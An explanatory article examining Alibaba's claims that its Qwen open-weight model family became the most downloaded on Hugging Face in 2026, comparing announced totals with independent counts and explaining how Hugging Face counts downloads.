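# Alibaba's Qwen as the Most Downloaded Open AI Model Family, January 2026

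## What Qwen, open-weight models and Hugging Face are

In January 2026 the Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, announced that downloads of its AI models from the website Hugging Face had reached 700 million, more than any other open model family. Qwen had passed Llama, the American company Meta's model family, by October 2025, according to Hugging Face data cited by the news agency Xinhua in *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (China Daily, 2026).

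Qwen is a family of models made by Alibaba. The company introduced a large language model, Tongyi Qianwen, in April 2023, and on 3 August it released two smaller related models, Qwen-7B and Qwen-7B-Chat, for others to download. TechNode (2023) reported that no other major Chinese technology company had yet done this. By January 2026 Alibaba had released nearly 400 Qwen models, in many sizes and for different tasks. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Alibaba kept expanding the family instead of building it around one flagship model. The 700 million downloads are therefore a total for several hundred models, some of which have little in common except their name and developer.

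### What a download contains

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. The program carries out calculations in a fixed order, and the weights determine the result. The weights start out random. During training, software compares the model's prediction of the next fragment of a text with the real one and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, and the weights store whatever the model learns.

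Most companies with leading models keep the weights private. Fortune (2026) includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, at least for their most advanced models. Customers send text to the company's computers and get an answer back. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to copy, and cannot recall a copy or switch it off. Anyone with a strong enough computer can run the model without an account or an internet connection, and the developer never learns what they used it for. They can also train it further on their own documents and publish the altered version, which other people can alter in turn.

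People in the industry watch download figures because developers build products on open models. Rai (2026) explains in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that adoption gives an idea of whose technology developers are choosing to build on.

Qwen's licences vary, and they determine what someone who downloads a model may legally do with it. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets developers use, change and redistribute the model commercially if they meet a few conditions. It released a much larger model of the same generation under its own terms. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026), a business that sells access to that model, or builds an AI work assistant on it, needs a separate licence once its revenue passes $50 million in any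 twelve months. Purely internal use is exempt. Qwen has had limits like this since its first models in 2023, which were free for commercial users only below 100 million monthly active users, though few downloaders will ever come near either threshold.

### Open weights and open source

The press usually calls such models "open source", and so does Alibaba. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the term more strictly. Version 1.0 of its definition of open source AI requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it. To make this possible, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent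 system. If some of the data cannot be shared, the developer must instead fully describe what it was and how they obtained, selected and filtered it.

Hardly any well-known model meets that last condition. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, compared sixteen notable open releases in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the data recipe the definition requires. Qwen follows the same pattern. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an August 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Alibaba's largest open model at the time as undisclosed.

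Ai2 (2026), an American research institute, publishes training data as well as weights for its models, and Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model. The extra material matters little to someone who only wants a working chatbot, but more to someone who wants to know why the model behaves as it does or to remove something it learned. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that without data and code, everyone downstream inherits the original developer's decisions as defaults they cannot fully audit.

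Not everyone accepts the strict definition. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) states that the definition failed to gain support, and that "open weight" has been replacing "open source" as the ordinary term. Other groups grade each component separately. The European Open Source AI Index, for example, treats openness as a matter of degree and places Meta's Llama, which has little open except its weights, well below Ai2's OLMo.

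Qwen is often called the world's most popular "open-source" AI system, but "most downloaded open-weight family" is more exact. Many Qwen models carry a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves for software, which is a fair reason to call them open source. However, models with undisclosed training data don't meet the Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which rules out Qwen and nearly all of its competitors.

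### Sizes, versions and copies

The "7B" in Qwen-7B stands for about seven billion parameters. Models with more parameters are generally more capable, but they are also bigger files and need more expensive computers. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the 27 billion parameters of Qwen3.8-27B take up about 54 gigabytes, more than most home computers can hold in memory.

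The usual way around this is quantisation, which means rounding the numbers to a lower precision and losing some quality. At four bits per parameter, the same 27 billion numbers need about 13.5 gigabytes, which is why Alibaba can say the model will run on a laptop. Other people often make quantised copies and upload them as separate models. Unsloth, a community account on Hugging Face, specialises in quantised copies and copies prepared for further training, many of them made from Qwen, according to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes.

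Some large models have two sizes in their names. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters in total but uses only 95 billion of them for any one piece of text. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. It reduces computation but not storage, and almost nobody could run that model at home because all 2.4 trillion parameters must still be available.

The first two Qwen releases were a base model, Qwen-7B, and a chat model, Qwen-7B-Chat. A base model is trained only to continue text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because many documents do. Qwen-7B-Chat is the same model after additional training on conversations, so that it answers. Alibaba Cloud described it as the "conversationally fine-tuned version". Developers now mostly call such models "instruction-tuned", and they are what most people picture when they think of a chatbot.

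Such additional training is called fine-tuning, and both the model's maker and outsiders can do it. A hospital might fine-tune a Qwen model on medical notes. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several Qwen models on text generated by its R1 model and published the results under the DeepSeek name. Derivatives include fine-tuned models, quantised copies, and models made by merging or converting existing ones.

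An embedding model turns a passage into a long list of numbers instead of writing text. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so a search system can find relevant documents by comparing the lists. Qwen's page on Hugging Face offers several kinds of model besides chatbots, including Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which handles images as well as text. A download of an embedding model adds one to the family's total, the same as a download of the largest chatbot.

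### Hugging Face and ModelScope

Hugging Face began in 2016 as a chatbot company, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast, with users creating new AI repositories*, and became the place where developers share models. On its main site, the Hub, each model has a repository, which is a folder that records every change, and a page where the maker describes what the model is for. Qwen-7B and Qwen-7B-Chat therefore have separate repositories and download counts, and a quantised copy uploaded by another user has its own too.

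Hugging Face hosts more than three million models and a million datasets, according to its *Hub documentation* in December 2026, and had 13 million users in 2025. In its spring survey of the site, Hugging Face (2026) found that about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each and that the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, so a model family's total can come largely from a few repositories.

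*Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study by Longpre and colleagues, describes the Hub as the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. That makes it the natural place to compare developers. But its download counts leave out models obtained elsewhere and copies a company shares within its own network, as TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model, by a smaller margin* points out.

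Outside Hugging Face, the most important site for Qwen is ModelScope, a similar site in China. Alibaba started it in November 2022 with a committee of the China Computer Federation, the country's society of computer scientists. It had some 2,300 models after a year. By April 2026 it had over 170,000 models and 25 million users, according to *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a report from ModelScope itself. The report describes the site as neutral and non-profit, and ModelScope does carry models from Alibaba's competitors, including Tencent and DeepSeek. However, Hugging Face refers to it as Alibaba's own platform.

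The January figure of 700 million downloads covers Hugging Face alone. The figure of more than three billion that Alibaba announced in August 2026 refers to models it distributes on both sites, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### The main rivals

To become the most downloaded family, Qwen had to overtake Meta's Llama. Meta opened Llama in February 2023, half a year before the first Qwen download, when outside developers had few capable models to work from. Meta later mixed open releases with closed ones. It returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with a model under another name, Muse Glimmer, which Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) introduced. Some rankings list "Meta" and others "Llama", and since that release the two names have not been interchangeable.

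DeepSeek drew worldwide attention to Chinese open models with R1 in January 2025. A year later it had more followers on Hugging Face than any other organisation, while Qwen, the most downloaded family, ranked fourth. Mistral, a French company, is the best-known European developer of open-weight models, and the European Open Source AI Index has criticised it for releasing weights without data. Gemma is Google's open-weight family and GPT-OSS is OpenAI's. Both companies earn their money mainly from models that nobody can download. Hugging Face lists Gemma and GPT-OSS among the alternatives for Western organisations that would rather not depend on Chinese models.

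### Model downloads, app downloads and cloud customers

News reports have repeatedly confused downloads of Qwen's weights with other kinds of use. MEXC's *Qwen tops global AI rankings with 700 million users* (2026), on the news page of a cryptocurrency exchange, correctly reports 700 million downloads in its opening line but calls them users in its headline. Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen Overtakes Western Rivals In Global AI Adoption* calls them "700 Million Installs". A download count doesn't show how many users or installations a model has, because an automated system can download the same model many times without adding a user, and a company that downloads it once may serve it to a million customers.

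Alibaba also has a chatbot app called Qwen, which makes the confusion easier. It gave the name to its older Tongyi app in November 2025 and announced 10 million downloads in the first week of the public test (Alibaba, 2025). These were app installations, mostly by people who will never handle model weights, and the model behind the app runs on Alibaba's computers. The app passed 100 million monthly users on 15 January 2026, within days of the model download announcement, according to DoNews' *月活从306万到1.58亿*, a Chinese article on the app's first year.

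The app's own figures are hard to compare. Alibaba Cloud reported more than 300 million monthly users "across all platforms" for February 2026, while DoNews reported 158 million for September. The first figure may well include people who used Qwen outside the app, and a three-billion-yuan holiday promotion ran that February.

Developers who do not want to run a model themselves can send requests to Alibaba's cloud and pay by the token, a fragment of a word. Alibaba charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8-Max, but also let people download the weights and run the model without paying Alibaba for computing. Use of the cloud service does not add to the download count on Hugging Face. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Alibaba (2026) reported on the paid model service and the app separately. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on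 in-house chips* (2026) reported that the company's revenue from AI-related products reached 17.92 billion yuan, about $2.67 billion, in the quarter to September 2026, but that category includes more than Qwen and is of little use for judging any one model.

Some Qwen models are available only to paying customers. Alibaba put Qwen4-Max on general sale through its QwenCloud service on 16 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026), and did not release the weights. Use of the model will therefore add nothing to Qwen's downloads.

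## What Alibaba and the press reported in January 2026

Reports of the 700 million figure appeared over five days. On Friday 9 January, AIBase, which the press described only as a consultancy, published research on Qwen's downloads. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, and other business outlets reported on it the following Monday. On Tuesday 13 January, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published a report citing the Qwen team. Alibaba later said Qwen had reached one billion downloads on 21 January, eight days after Xinhua's report.

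### From AIBase to Xinhua

AIBase's main finding was an estimate that Qwen's downloads in December 2025 exceeded those of the next eight most popular developers on Hugging Face combined. *Alibaba Cloud's Qwen Hits 700 Million Downloads, Developers Swarm* (Lahiri, 2026) reported that AIBase was citing Hugging Face data. AIBase also wrote that developers around the world had built "tens of thousands of real-world applications" on Qwen. Download data cannot support that claim, and neither Lahiri nor MEXC, which ran a similar article the same day, mentioned any other basis for it.

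The two articles are probably not independent. Both print the same sentence from AIBase with the word "Chinese" added in square brackets, which two reporters working separately would be unlikely to do. Lahiri credits the South China Morning Post, and the MEXC article, which the exchange reposted from elsewhere, is most likely based on the same newspaper's report. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, a fact included in the MEXC article but not in Lahiri's. The newspaper may well have reported the research accurately, but a reader who saw several articles on 12 January had probably seen its story several times.

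The Qwen team told Xinhua, whose report China Daily carried, that its models had reached 700 million downloads on Hugging Face "as of this month", that Alibaba had released nearly 400 of them openly, and that other people had made more than 180,000 derivatives. The team also said that Qwen's downloads had grown faster since mid-2025 than those of any other of the "five major open-source model vendors". Xinhua cited Hugging Face data for both the December comparison and the overtaking of Llama. The city government of Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters, published the same text as China Daily on its website.

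Anyone can check the number of models by counting the repositories on Qwen's Hugging Face page, and "nearly 400" is consistent with the 460 or more that Alibaba gave in August. The growth claim is nearly impossible to check because Xinhua's report doesn't name the five vendors or give their growth rates. The derivative figure is doubtful because Hugging Face counted only 151,448 Qwen derivatives seven months later, in an August report quoted by Constellation Research.

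The source of the 700 million figure is less clear. Lahiri and MEXC both credit AIBase with the December comparison but give no source for the 700 million. Xinhua attributes it to the team that makes the models.

### Where AIBase probably got its figures

Hugging Face's website does not show a model family's download history by month, so counting a family's downloads in December requires records from before and after that month. Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand of Interconnects, a publication that follows open models, have run a program since July 2025 that saves the download total of every public model each day. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) describes the method.

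One chart in *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, which Interconnects published in January 2026, shows that Qwen had more downloads in December than eight other organisations combined. The press attributed this comparison to AIBase.

The choice of organisations is the best clue that AIBase took it from the Interconnects chart. Xinhua named the eight as Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Zhipu AI, Moonshot and MiniMax. The chart has the same eight, with Zhipu AI under its newer name, Z.ai. Google is missing from both, although a ranking of developers by downloads would probably include it. In Lambert and Brand's figures, one small Google model, gemma-3-1b-it, had 36.5 million downloads by May 2026, while no MiniMax model was among the ten most downloaded in any size class. The eight are therefore the organisations that Interconnects was tracking for its chart, not the "next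 eight most popular", and someone seems to have later presented them as a ranking.

This evidence is circumstantial. None of the January news reports mentions Interconnects, and AIBase could conceivably have compiled the same list from Hugging Face data itself. A later post, AI CERTs' *Alibaba Qwen Model Downloads*, says Interconnects' daily records confirmed the 700 million figure. But AI CERTs, which sells professional certifications, attached a notice that some of its content may be AI-generated. The post also contains errors, so it adds little evidence.

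If AIBase did use the Interconnects data, the December comparison came from people outside Alibaba who publish their method, so it deserves more trust than a press release. It also had limits that the news reports left out. Interconnects called downloads "a very noisy metric", though still the best one available, and its charts covered 1,152 language models that it considered representative. In the January coverage, only Lahiri's phrase "estimated downloads" reflected this caution, and MEXC and Xinhua dropped "estimated".

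### 700 million and one billion in the same month

Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026), filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange on 19 March, states that Qwen had passed one billion cumulative downloads on Hugging Face "as of January 21, 2026". The figure therefore excludes downloads from ModelScope. Alibaba (2026) repeated it on its news site on the day of the filing.

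Alibaba was probably not the first to publish the billion-download figure. AI CERTs mentioned press releases and social media posts that already cited it, but did not identify any of them and objected that no primary source supported the number. The March filing is a primary source. It is still unclear who published the figure first, and whether Alibaba announced it on 21 January or only settled on that date afterwards.

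A stock exchange filing is better evidence than an interview, because a listed company can get into serious trouble for misleading its investors. However, the results were unaudited, the exchange takes no responsibility for what companies file, and Alibaba did not explain how it added up the downloads. In the same sentence, Alibaba also called Qwen the world's "most widely used" open-source family, with only the downloads as evidence.

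The two January totals cannot both be current figures from the same count. Qwen would have needed 300 million downloads in nine days, or about 33 million a day, to get from 700 million on 12 January to one billion on 21 January. Lambert and Brand counted 87.5 million downloads in December, which is less than 3 million a day. In February, when Alibaba released its Qwen3.5 models, Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million, or about 5.5 million a day.

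Their running total, which reached 942.1 million Qwen downloads by the end of February 2026, allows a more direct check. Subtracting February's 153.6 million leaves 788.5 million at the end of January. If January's downloads were between December's and February's, Qwen started the year with between 635 and 701 million. It would then have reached 700 million by about 14 January at the latest, and possibly before the new year. That agrees well with the press reports of 12 and 13 January. On the 21st, however, the total would have been between 739 and 760 million, roughly 250 million below Alibaba's figure.

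A count like this is likely to be low because Lambert and Brand include only models that produce text, leaving out embedding models and image generators. They also removed suspicious spikes from the data for the period before mid-July 2025, so any downloads they discarded from that period are missing from all their later totals.

Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) got much higher numbers from Hugging Face data. They reported in mid-December that Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters had been downloaded more than 750 million times that year. That exceeds Lambert and Brand's count for the whole Qwen family by the end of 2025, even though it leaves out the larger Qwen2.5 models and every other generation. Praas and colleagues also counted more downloads for Meta's Llama. They found more than 500 million in 2025 for two versions, whereas Lambert and Brand had 476 million for all Llama models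 since late 2023. Qwen could easily have passed one billion downloads by 21 January on a count as broad as that of Praas and colleagues.

Alibaba's earlier announcements suggest it had been using a broad count for some time. In spring 2025, Alibaba Cloud claimed 300 million downloads "globally". In November, the World Internet Conference (2025), an organisation based in Beijing, put the number at more than 600 million in a profile of Qwen. The table compares the announced totals with Lambert and Brand's count. The ranges in the last column use the same assumption about January as above.

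| Date | Announced total | Where it appeared | Sites covered | Lambert and Brand's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 300 million | Alibaba Cloud | Not specified | Under 97 million (1 March) |
| 27 November 2025 | Over 600 million | World Internet Conference | Not specified | 547–614 million (1 December) |
| 13 January 2026 | 700 million | China Daily | Hugging Face | 635–701 million (1 January) |
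| 21 January 2026 | Over 1 billion | Alibaba | Hugging Face | 739–760 million |

The first row has the widest gap. Lambert and Brand had counted only 97 million downloads for all Chinese models combined by the start of March 2025. Even with fast growth in the following weeks, Qwen would have been far below 300 million on their count that spring. ModelScope downloads may explain some of the gap, since "globally" could include them.

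Without the 700 million figure, Alibaba's download totals form a plausible sequence. Growth from 600 million in late November to one billion on 21 January would have required about 7.3 million downloads a day. Hugging Face's count for the first seven months of 2026 averages about 9.6 million a day.

The 700 million most likely came from the narrower outside count, probably the one by Interconnects, and the billion from a full tally of Qwen's repositories. The Qwen team would then have repeated to Xinhua a number that had been in the newspapers the day before. The team may instead have used its own count and given Xinhua a total that was weeks out of date. Neither explanation requires anyone to have made up a number, but in both cases the apparent jump of 300 million within days never happened.

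### The three billion of August 2026

By August the download totals had grown, and reports disagreed about what they covered. On 14 August, Hugging Face published a report on open models that counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads so far in 2026. Alibaba emailed journalists a statement, and the press reported that Qwen had passed three billion downloads.

Rai, writing for Bloomberg, reported that the models had accumulated the three billion downloads "in the past six months". CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article that a Chinese trade promotion body republished, described the figure as a cumulative total for all platforms, including ModelScope. eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* also treated it as cumulative. *Dominance in open-source AI*, an article on the German technology site it-daily,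 repeated the six-month period but attributed the figure to Hugging Face, which had published no such figure. This made the company's own claim look like an independent finding.

The cumulative reading fits the other evidence much better. Alibaba had claimed one billion downloads on Hugging Face by 21 January, and Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion from January to July. These add up to 3.045 billion, but both include the first three weeks of January. At the January-to-July average rate, that overlap is about 200 million downloads, and the first two weeks of August would add about 135 million. The all-time Hugging Face total in mid-August was therefore close to three billion, though both inputs are uncertain.

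Hugging Face recorded only 2.045 billion downloads in seven months, so a total of three billion in six months would require about a billion from other sites. ModelScope is a large site, and this isn't impossible, but no published figure supports it. The cumulative reading has a smaller problem. If Hugging Face alone accounts for nearly all of the three billion, ModelScope can have added little, unless the true total was well above three billion and Alibaba reported a lower round number.

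TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* was more sceptical of Alibaba. It compared Alibaba's three billion downloads with Hugging Face's 2.045 billion and concluded that Alibaba's number was about a third larger. It is actually 47% larger, though the writer may have meant that Hugging Face's number is about a third smaller. More importantly, Hugging Face's figure covers seven months, while Alibaba's probably covers every download since 2023, so the difference isn't evidence that Alibaba exaggerated. TNW was right, though, that the larger number came from Alibaba and that Hugging Face had not confirmed it.

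Alibaba's next filing, *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), came out on 20 August, five days after Rai's article. Its section on models covers the release of Qwen3.8-Max but gives no download figure, so it neither repeats nor defines the three billion. The billion in the March filing, which came with a date and a named platform, remains the most precise total Alibaba has given shareholders.

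Even a precise total is a poor basis for ranking companies. According to AI CERTs, Llama had passed 1.2 billion downloads by April 2025, more than Alibaba claimed for Qwen nine months later. AI CERTs concluded from such numbers that Qwen was still behind Llama. But Lambert and Brand, who applied the same rules to both families, found that Qwen had almost twice Llama's total by the end of February 2026. Alibaba's announcements are decent evidence that Qwen had a very large and quickly growing number of downloads, but the claim that it had the most depends on counts made the same way for all the families.

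## How Hugging Face counts a download

Hugging Face publishes one set of rules for counting downloads of every public model on the Hub, and any comparison of Qwen's downloads with Llama's depends on those rules. It counts requests that reach its servers. A request can count as a download even if nobody receives any part of the model. A company that downloads a model once can then run it for years without adding to the count.

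### From a request to a count

A model's repository usually holds many files. A large model's weights may fill dozens, and other files hold the vocabulary, settings and licence. If every file counted, fetching a large model once would add dozens of downloads. According to *Models Download Stats*, Hugging Face therefore counts only requests for a few "query files", which stand for the whole repository.

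The usual query file is config.json, a short text file that describes the model's design, such as its number of layers. A program needs this information before it can use the weights. When someone loads Qwen-7B with Hugging Face's own software, the program requests config.json and the server adds one to the model's count. The program then fetches the weights, and the count stays the same however many files they are stored in. The server does all the counting, so the user's computer sends no separate report.

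Hugging Face counts both GET requests, which ask for a file, and HEAD requests, which ask only for information about it, such as its size or whether it has changed. A program that only checks whether its copy of config.json is up to date can therefore add a download, as can a researcher's script that reads config.json for thousands of models without downloading the weights.

Some software does not use config.json. Hugging Face lists the dozens of outside code libraries it supports in a public file, where each can have its own counting rule. For NeMo models, for example, it counts requests for files whose names end in .nemo. For Diffusers, a library for image generators, it counts requests for the index file that the library reads and for weights at the top level of the repository, which people often download by hand for other image programs. It ignores weights in subfolders because one load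 through the library would otherwise count several times. Anyone can propose a rule for a new library.

Hugging Face has a separate rule for GGUF, the usual format for quantised versions that people run on their own computers. It counts every GGUF file downloaded, because each one is self-contained. Repositories often offer the same model at several levels of precision, with a file for each, so copying a repository with twelve files adds twelve downloads. Hugging Face acknowledges the double counting but points out that most people and programs fetch only one file.

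Relying on query files can also leave real downloads uncounted. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a developer reported that people were downloading a model in two different ways and neither was counted. The repository had no recognised query file. When the developer added an unrelated dummy config.yaml, requests for that file did count. In another thread, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, two embedding models had shown zero downloads since their upload in July, although both had a config.json. Hugging Face's support staff helped trace the problem to a tag, "colpali", and the counts appeared once the uploader removed it. Presumably the tag had made the Hub apply another library's rule. Alibaba would soon notice a zero on a popular Qwen model, so such errors probably matter more for obscure repositories.

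### One user or a thousand

Hugging Face counts dataset downloads differently from model downloads. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, everything one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes counts as one download. Before September 2024, the Hub counted each call to the standard function for loading a dataset, excluding Hugging Face's own automated tests on GitHub. The published rules for models include neither a five-minute window nor an exclusion for tests.

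Alibaba could see more than the public. Organisations on a paid plan can get daily figures for each of their repositories, but Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* warns that these "are not deduplicated by user", so a thousand downloads could come from a thousand users or from one. For a further fee, Hugging Face supplies a log with one line for every request. Each line gives the type of request, the country, and a scrambled code for the user's account, or for their internet address if they were not logged in. Alibaba could use this log to estimate how many users download Qwen. The totals it announced in January, March and August 2026 were plain download counts.

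### An invented example

Suppose a software company runs an automated test of its product 200 times a day. Each test starts a new virtual machine, downloads a small Qwen model from the Hub, checks a few answers and shuts the machine down. Nothing stays on the machine, so the next test downloads the model again. This adds about 6,000 downloads a month, although the company uses the model only for testing.

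A second company that copies a large Qwen model to its own servers once adds one download, even if the chatbot it builds on the model serves a million users.

Both companies are invented, but the arithmetic follows from the published rules. The table shows how much a stricter rule would help.

| Counting rule | Test pipeline, per month | Company with a million users |
|---|---|---|
| The Hub's rule for models | 6,000 | 1 |
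| The Hub's rule for datasets, if the tests run in ten bursts of 20 a day | 300 | 1 |
| One download per user per day | 30 | 1 |

The dataset rule lowers the count only if the tests come in bursts. Two hundred tests spread evenly over a day are 7.2 minutes apart, so every one would still count. Even under the strictest rule in the table, the test pipeline registers thirty times as many downloads as the company with a million users. The last two rows also assume that all the test machines share one internet address or account. Rented machines often get a new address each time they start, so a system that counts by address would record them as new users.

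The second company's single download is also a simplification. Hugging Face's software keeps a local copy, or cache, of each file it fetches. According to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, a program that requests a cached file still contacts the Hub to check for a newer version, unless the user has switched on offline mode. Since HEAD requests count, a company that loads its model this way could add a download whenever a server restarts. A reply in the forum thread about the two embedding models says instead that repeat runs from a cache add nothing, but the documentation is better evidence than a forum reply. A company that has moved the weights into its own storage and loads them from there does add only one download.

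In July 2026 Hugging Face released a new version of the software, described in Hugging Face's *[v1.22.0] Sandboxes, faster downloads, and a rebuilt CLI*, that keeps a list of each repository's files on the user's disk. When a program requests a whole repository that it already has, the new version makes one call to check which revision is current. Earlier versions sent a request about every file, presumably including config.json. As people update, some repeat loads may therefore stop counting as downloads, and a model's monthly total could fall without anyone using it less.

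### What inflates the count

Automated tests are the best documented cause of inflated counts. The page for *tiny-random-OPTForCausalLM* showed 316,506 downloads in one month in 2025. The model is tiny and has random weights, so it can only produce nonsense. It belongs to Hugging Face's internal testing organisation. Programmers use models like this to check quickly that their software runs.

Real models get test traffic as well. *Economies of Open Intelligence* notes that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, downloads Meta's OPT-125M, a small, old model, during its automatic tests. Software teams usually run such tests on every proposed change. Luu (2026) reports in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* that vLLM's developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026. If each change triggered one new download, this project alone would account for about 1,900 downloads a month. The true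 number could be much higher, because tests often run several times on a change before anyone merges it, or lower if the test machines keep a copy of the model.

Lambert and Brand suspect that the effect is strongest for small models with a new or unusual design, because programmers can use one in tests to represent every model with the same design. If they are right, Qwen should benefit more than most families, since Alibaba keeps releasing new generations that include small versions.

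Bots and repeated fetching add more downloads. Praas and colleagues mention that some people download a model again each time they want to use it, and that someone could do so deliberately to raise the count. AI coding agents are a newer source of traffic, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of Hugging Face's mid-year report. Hugging Face's hosted service has also raised the counts in the past. In *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak asked why a private model that nobody had used showed 11 downloads. A reply confirmed that the service loaded the model in the background and that each load counted as a download.

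Occasionally a count is hard to believe. In *🚩 Report*, llama-anon asked whether the counter was faulty when one audio model showed 758 million downloads in a month, more than the total the Qwen team claimed in January 2026 for all its models since 2023.

### What hides use

Copying within a company is one of several reasons the count misses some use. Lambert and Brand also point to cloud providers and online software services, which may keep and run their own copies of popular models. People who run models at home with LM Studio, a desktop program, need to download a model only once, however often they use it.

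The Hub's count also leaves out downloads from ModelScope, which probably lowers Qwen's total more than Llama's, though it is unclear by how much. It counts quantised copies separately, so downloads of Unsloth's version of a Qwen model don't add to Alibaba's total.

Together, these errors favour small models over large ones. Tests mostly use small models because they load quickly, while the largest models tend to run on a few big servers that many people share. Lambert and Brand write that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely collects 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, found that a small embedding model led the whole site in July 2026 with 255.4 million downloads, 9.1% of the total for the 3,000 most popular models. People do run embedding models in large numbers,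 but these models are not chatbots, so the site's ranking cannot be read as a ranking of chatbots.

### All-time totals can fall

The Hub's public interface provides only two download counts for each model, one for the last 30 days and one for all time. A user, hongrach, received this answer after asking for a monthly history in *How to track dataset downloads over time?* Lambert and Brand work around the missing history by saving the all-time total at different dates and subtracting each total from the next.

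Subtraction works only if the all-time number never goes down, but it fell for at least three models in June 2026. A developer who was saving daily readings posted them in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026). Between 8 and 13 June, the total for Qwen3.5-4B fell 8.6%, from 19,704,972 to 18,001,904. The totals for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell 3.6% and 10.4%. A running total should not fall, unlike the 30-day number, which can drop as busy days leave the period.

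Hugging Face replied that this was a known issue its team was working on, but gave no cause in the thread. The lower numbers may have been wrong, or Hugging Face may have been removing downloads that should never have counted. Another participant had collected older cases of counts that stopped updating, but knew of no clear earlier case of an all-time total falling. Similar losses across a model family with a billion downloads would lower its total by 36 to 104 million.

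yjernite, in *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, wrote for Hugging Face's research data group that no single "true download count" exists. The result depends on choices such as which requests to include and when to remove spam, and on things Hugging Face cannot always observe, such as people who connect through a VPN, a service that hides their real address. The group's advice is to treat the numbers as noisy and allow for that when reporting results.

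### Two ways of cleaning the data

Most serious research on Qwen's downloads uses one of two datasets. Both are built from Hugging Face's records, but the records are cleaned very differently in each.

*Economies of Open Intelligence*, a paper co-written by Hugging Face researchers, uses the company's internal records, with weekly figures from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per model per day, the last rule in the table above. It includes repeat downloads on different days because, according to the paper's 2026 revision, returning to a model is often the strongest sign of continued use in the data. It also excludes every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which removes more than half of the 1.88 million models on the Hub but only 2.4% of the downloads.

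Removing repeats greatly reduces the count. The study covers 2.2 billion downloads, while *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* put the public total for all models at 45.4 billion on 1 October 2025, about twenty times as many. The dates differ by a few weeks and the study leaves out models that are no longer public, but repeat requests must explain most of the gap. Dividing Qwen's 700 million by twenty would still be wrong, because the proportion of repeats varies from model to model. Praas and colleagues note that large models such as DeepSeek-R1 look much more popular when each user is counted only once.

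Removing repeats still left downloads by old software that keeps loading old models. For its main analysis, the study therefore counts only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. The researchers call this the Rolling Window Filter and argue that better models are usually available by the end of that year. The broad pattern held when they repeated the analysis with a six-month limit and with no limit, although old embedding models took up a visibly larger share with no limit.

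Under the one-year limit, downloads of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, stop counting in July 2025, no matter how many people still run it. The limit favours developers like Alibaba that release new models every few months, because they always have some that are less than a year old. It is a reasonable way to measure what people are newly adopting, but less suitable for measuring what they use.

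For some results, the study also credits a derivative's downloads to the model it came from. A download of a fine-tuned Qwen model then counts for Qwen, whereas the Hub would credit whoever uploaded it. Both methods are defensible, but they can produce different rankings from the same data.

Lambert and Brand counted repeat downloads but limited which models they included. Their list for the ATOM Report has about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. They restricted it to models that produce text, which excludes the small specialised ones that dominate Hugging Face's totals. The results therefore depend on the researchers' judgement about what belongs on the list.

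For the first part of their history, Hugging Face gave Lambert and Brand past download data for Llama, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft, covering November 2023 to 10 July 2025. The data contained large unexplained swings, so they filtered out anomalous days using the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the daily figures. If a model gets between 10,000 and 14,000 downloads on the middle half of its days, the range is 4,000. They chose a multiplier of 2.5, so in the usual form of the method, any day above 24,000 (14,000 plus 2.5 times 4,000) would be an outlier. This would catch a fault in the counter, but it might also remove a real surge after a release.

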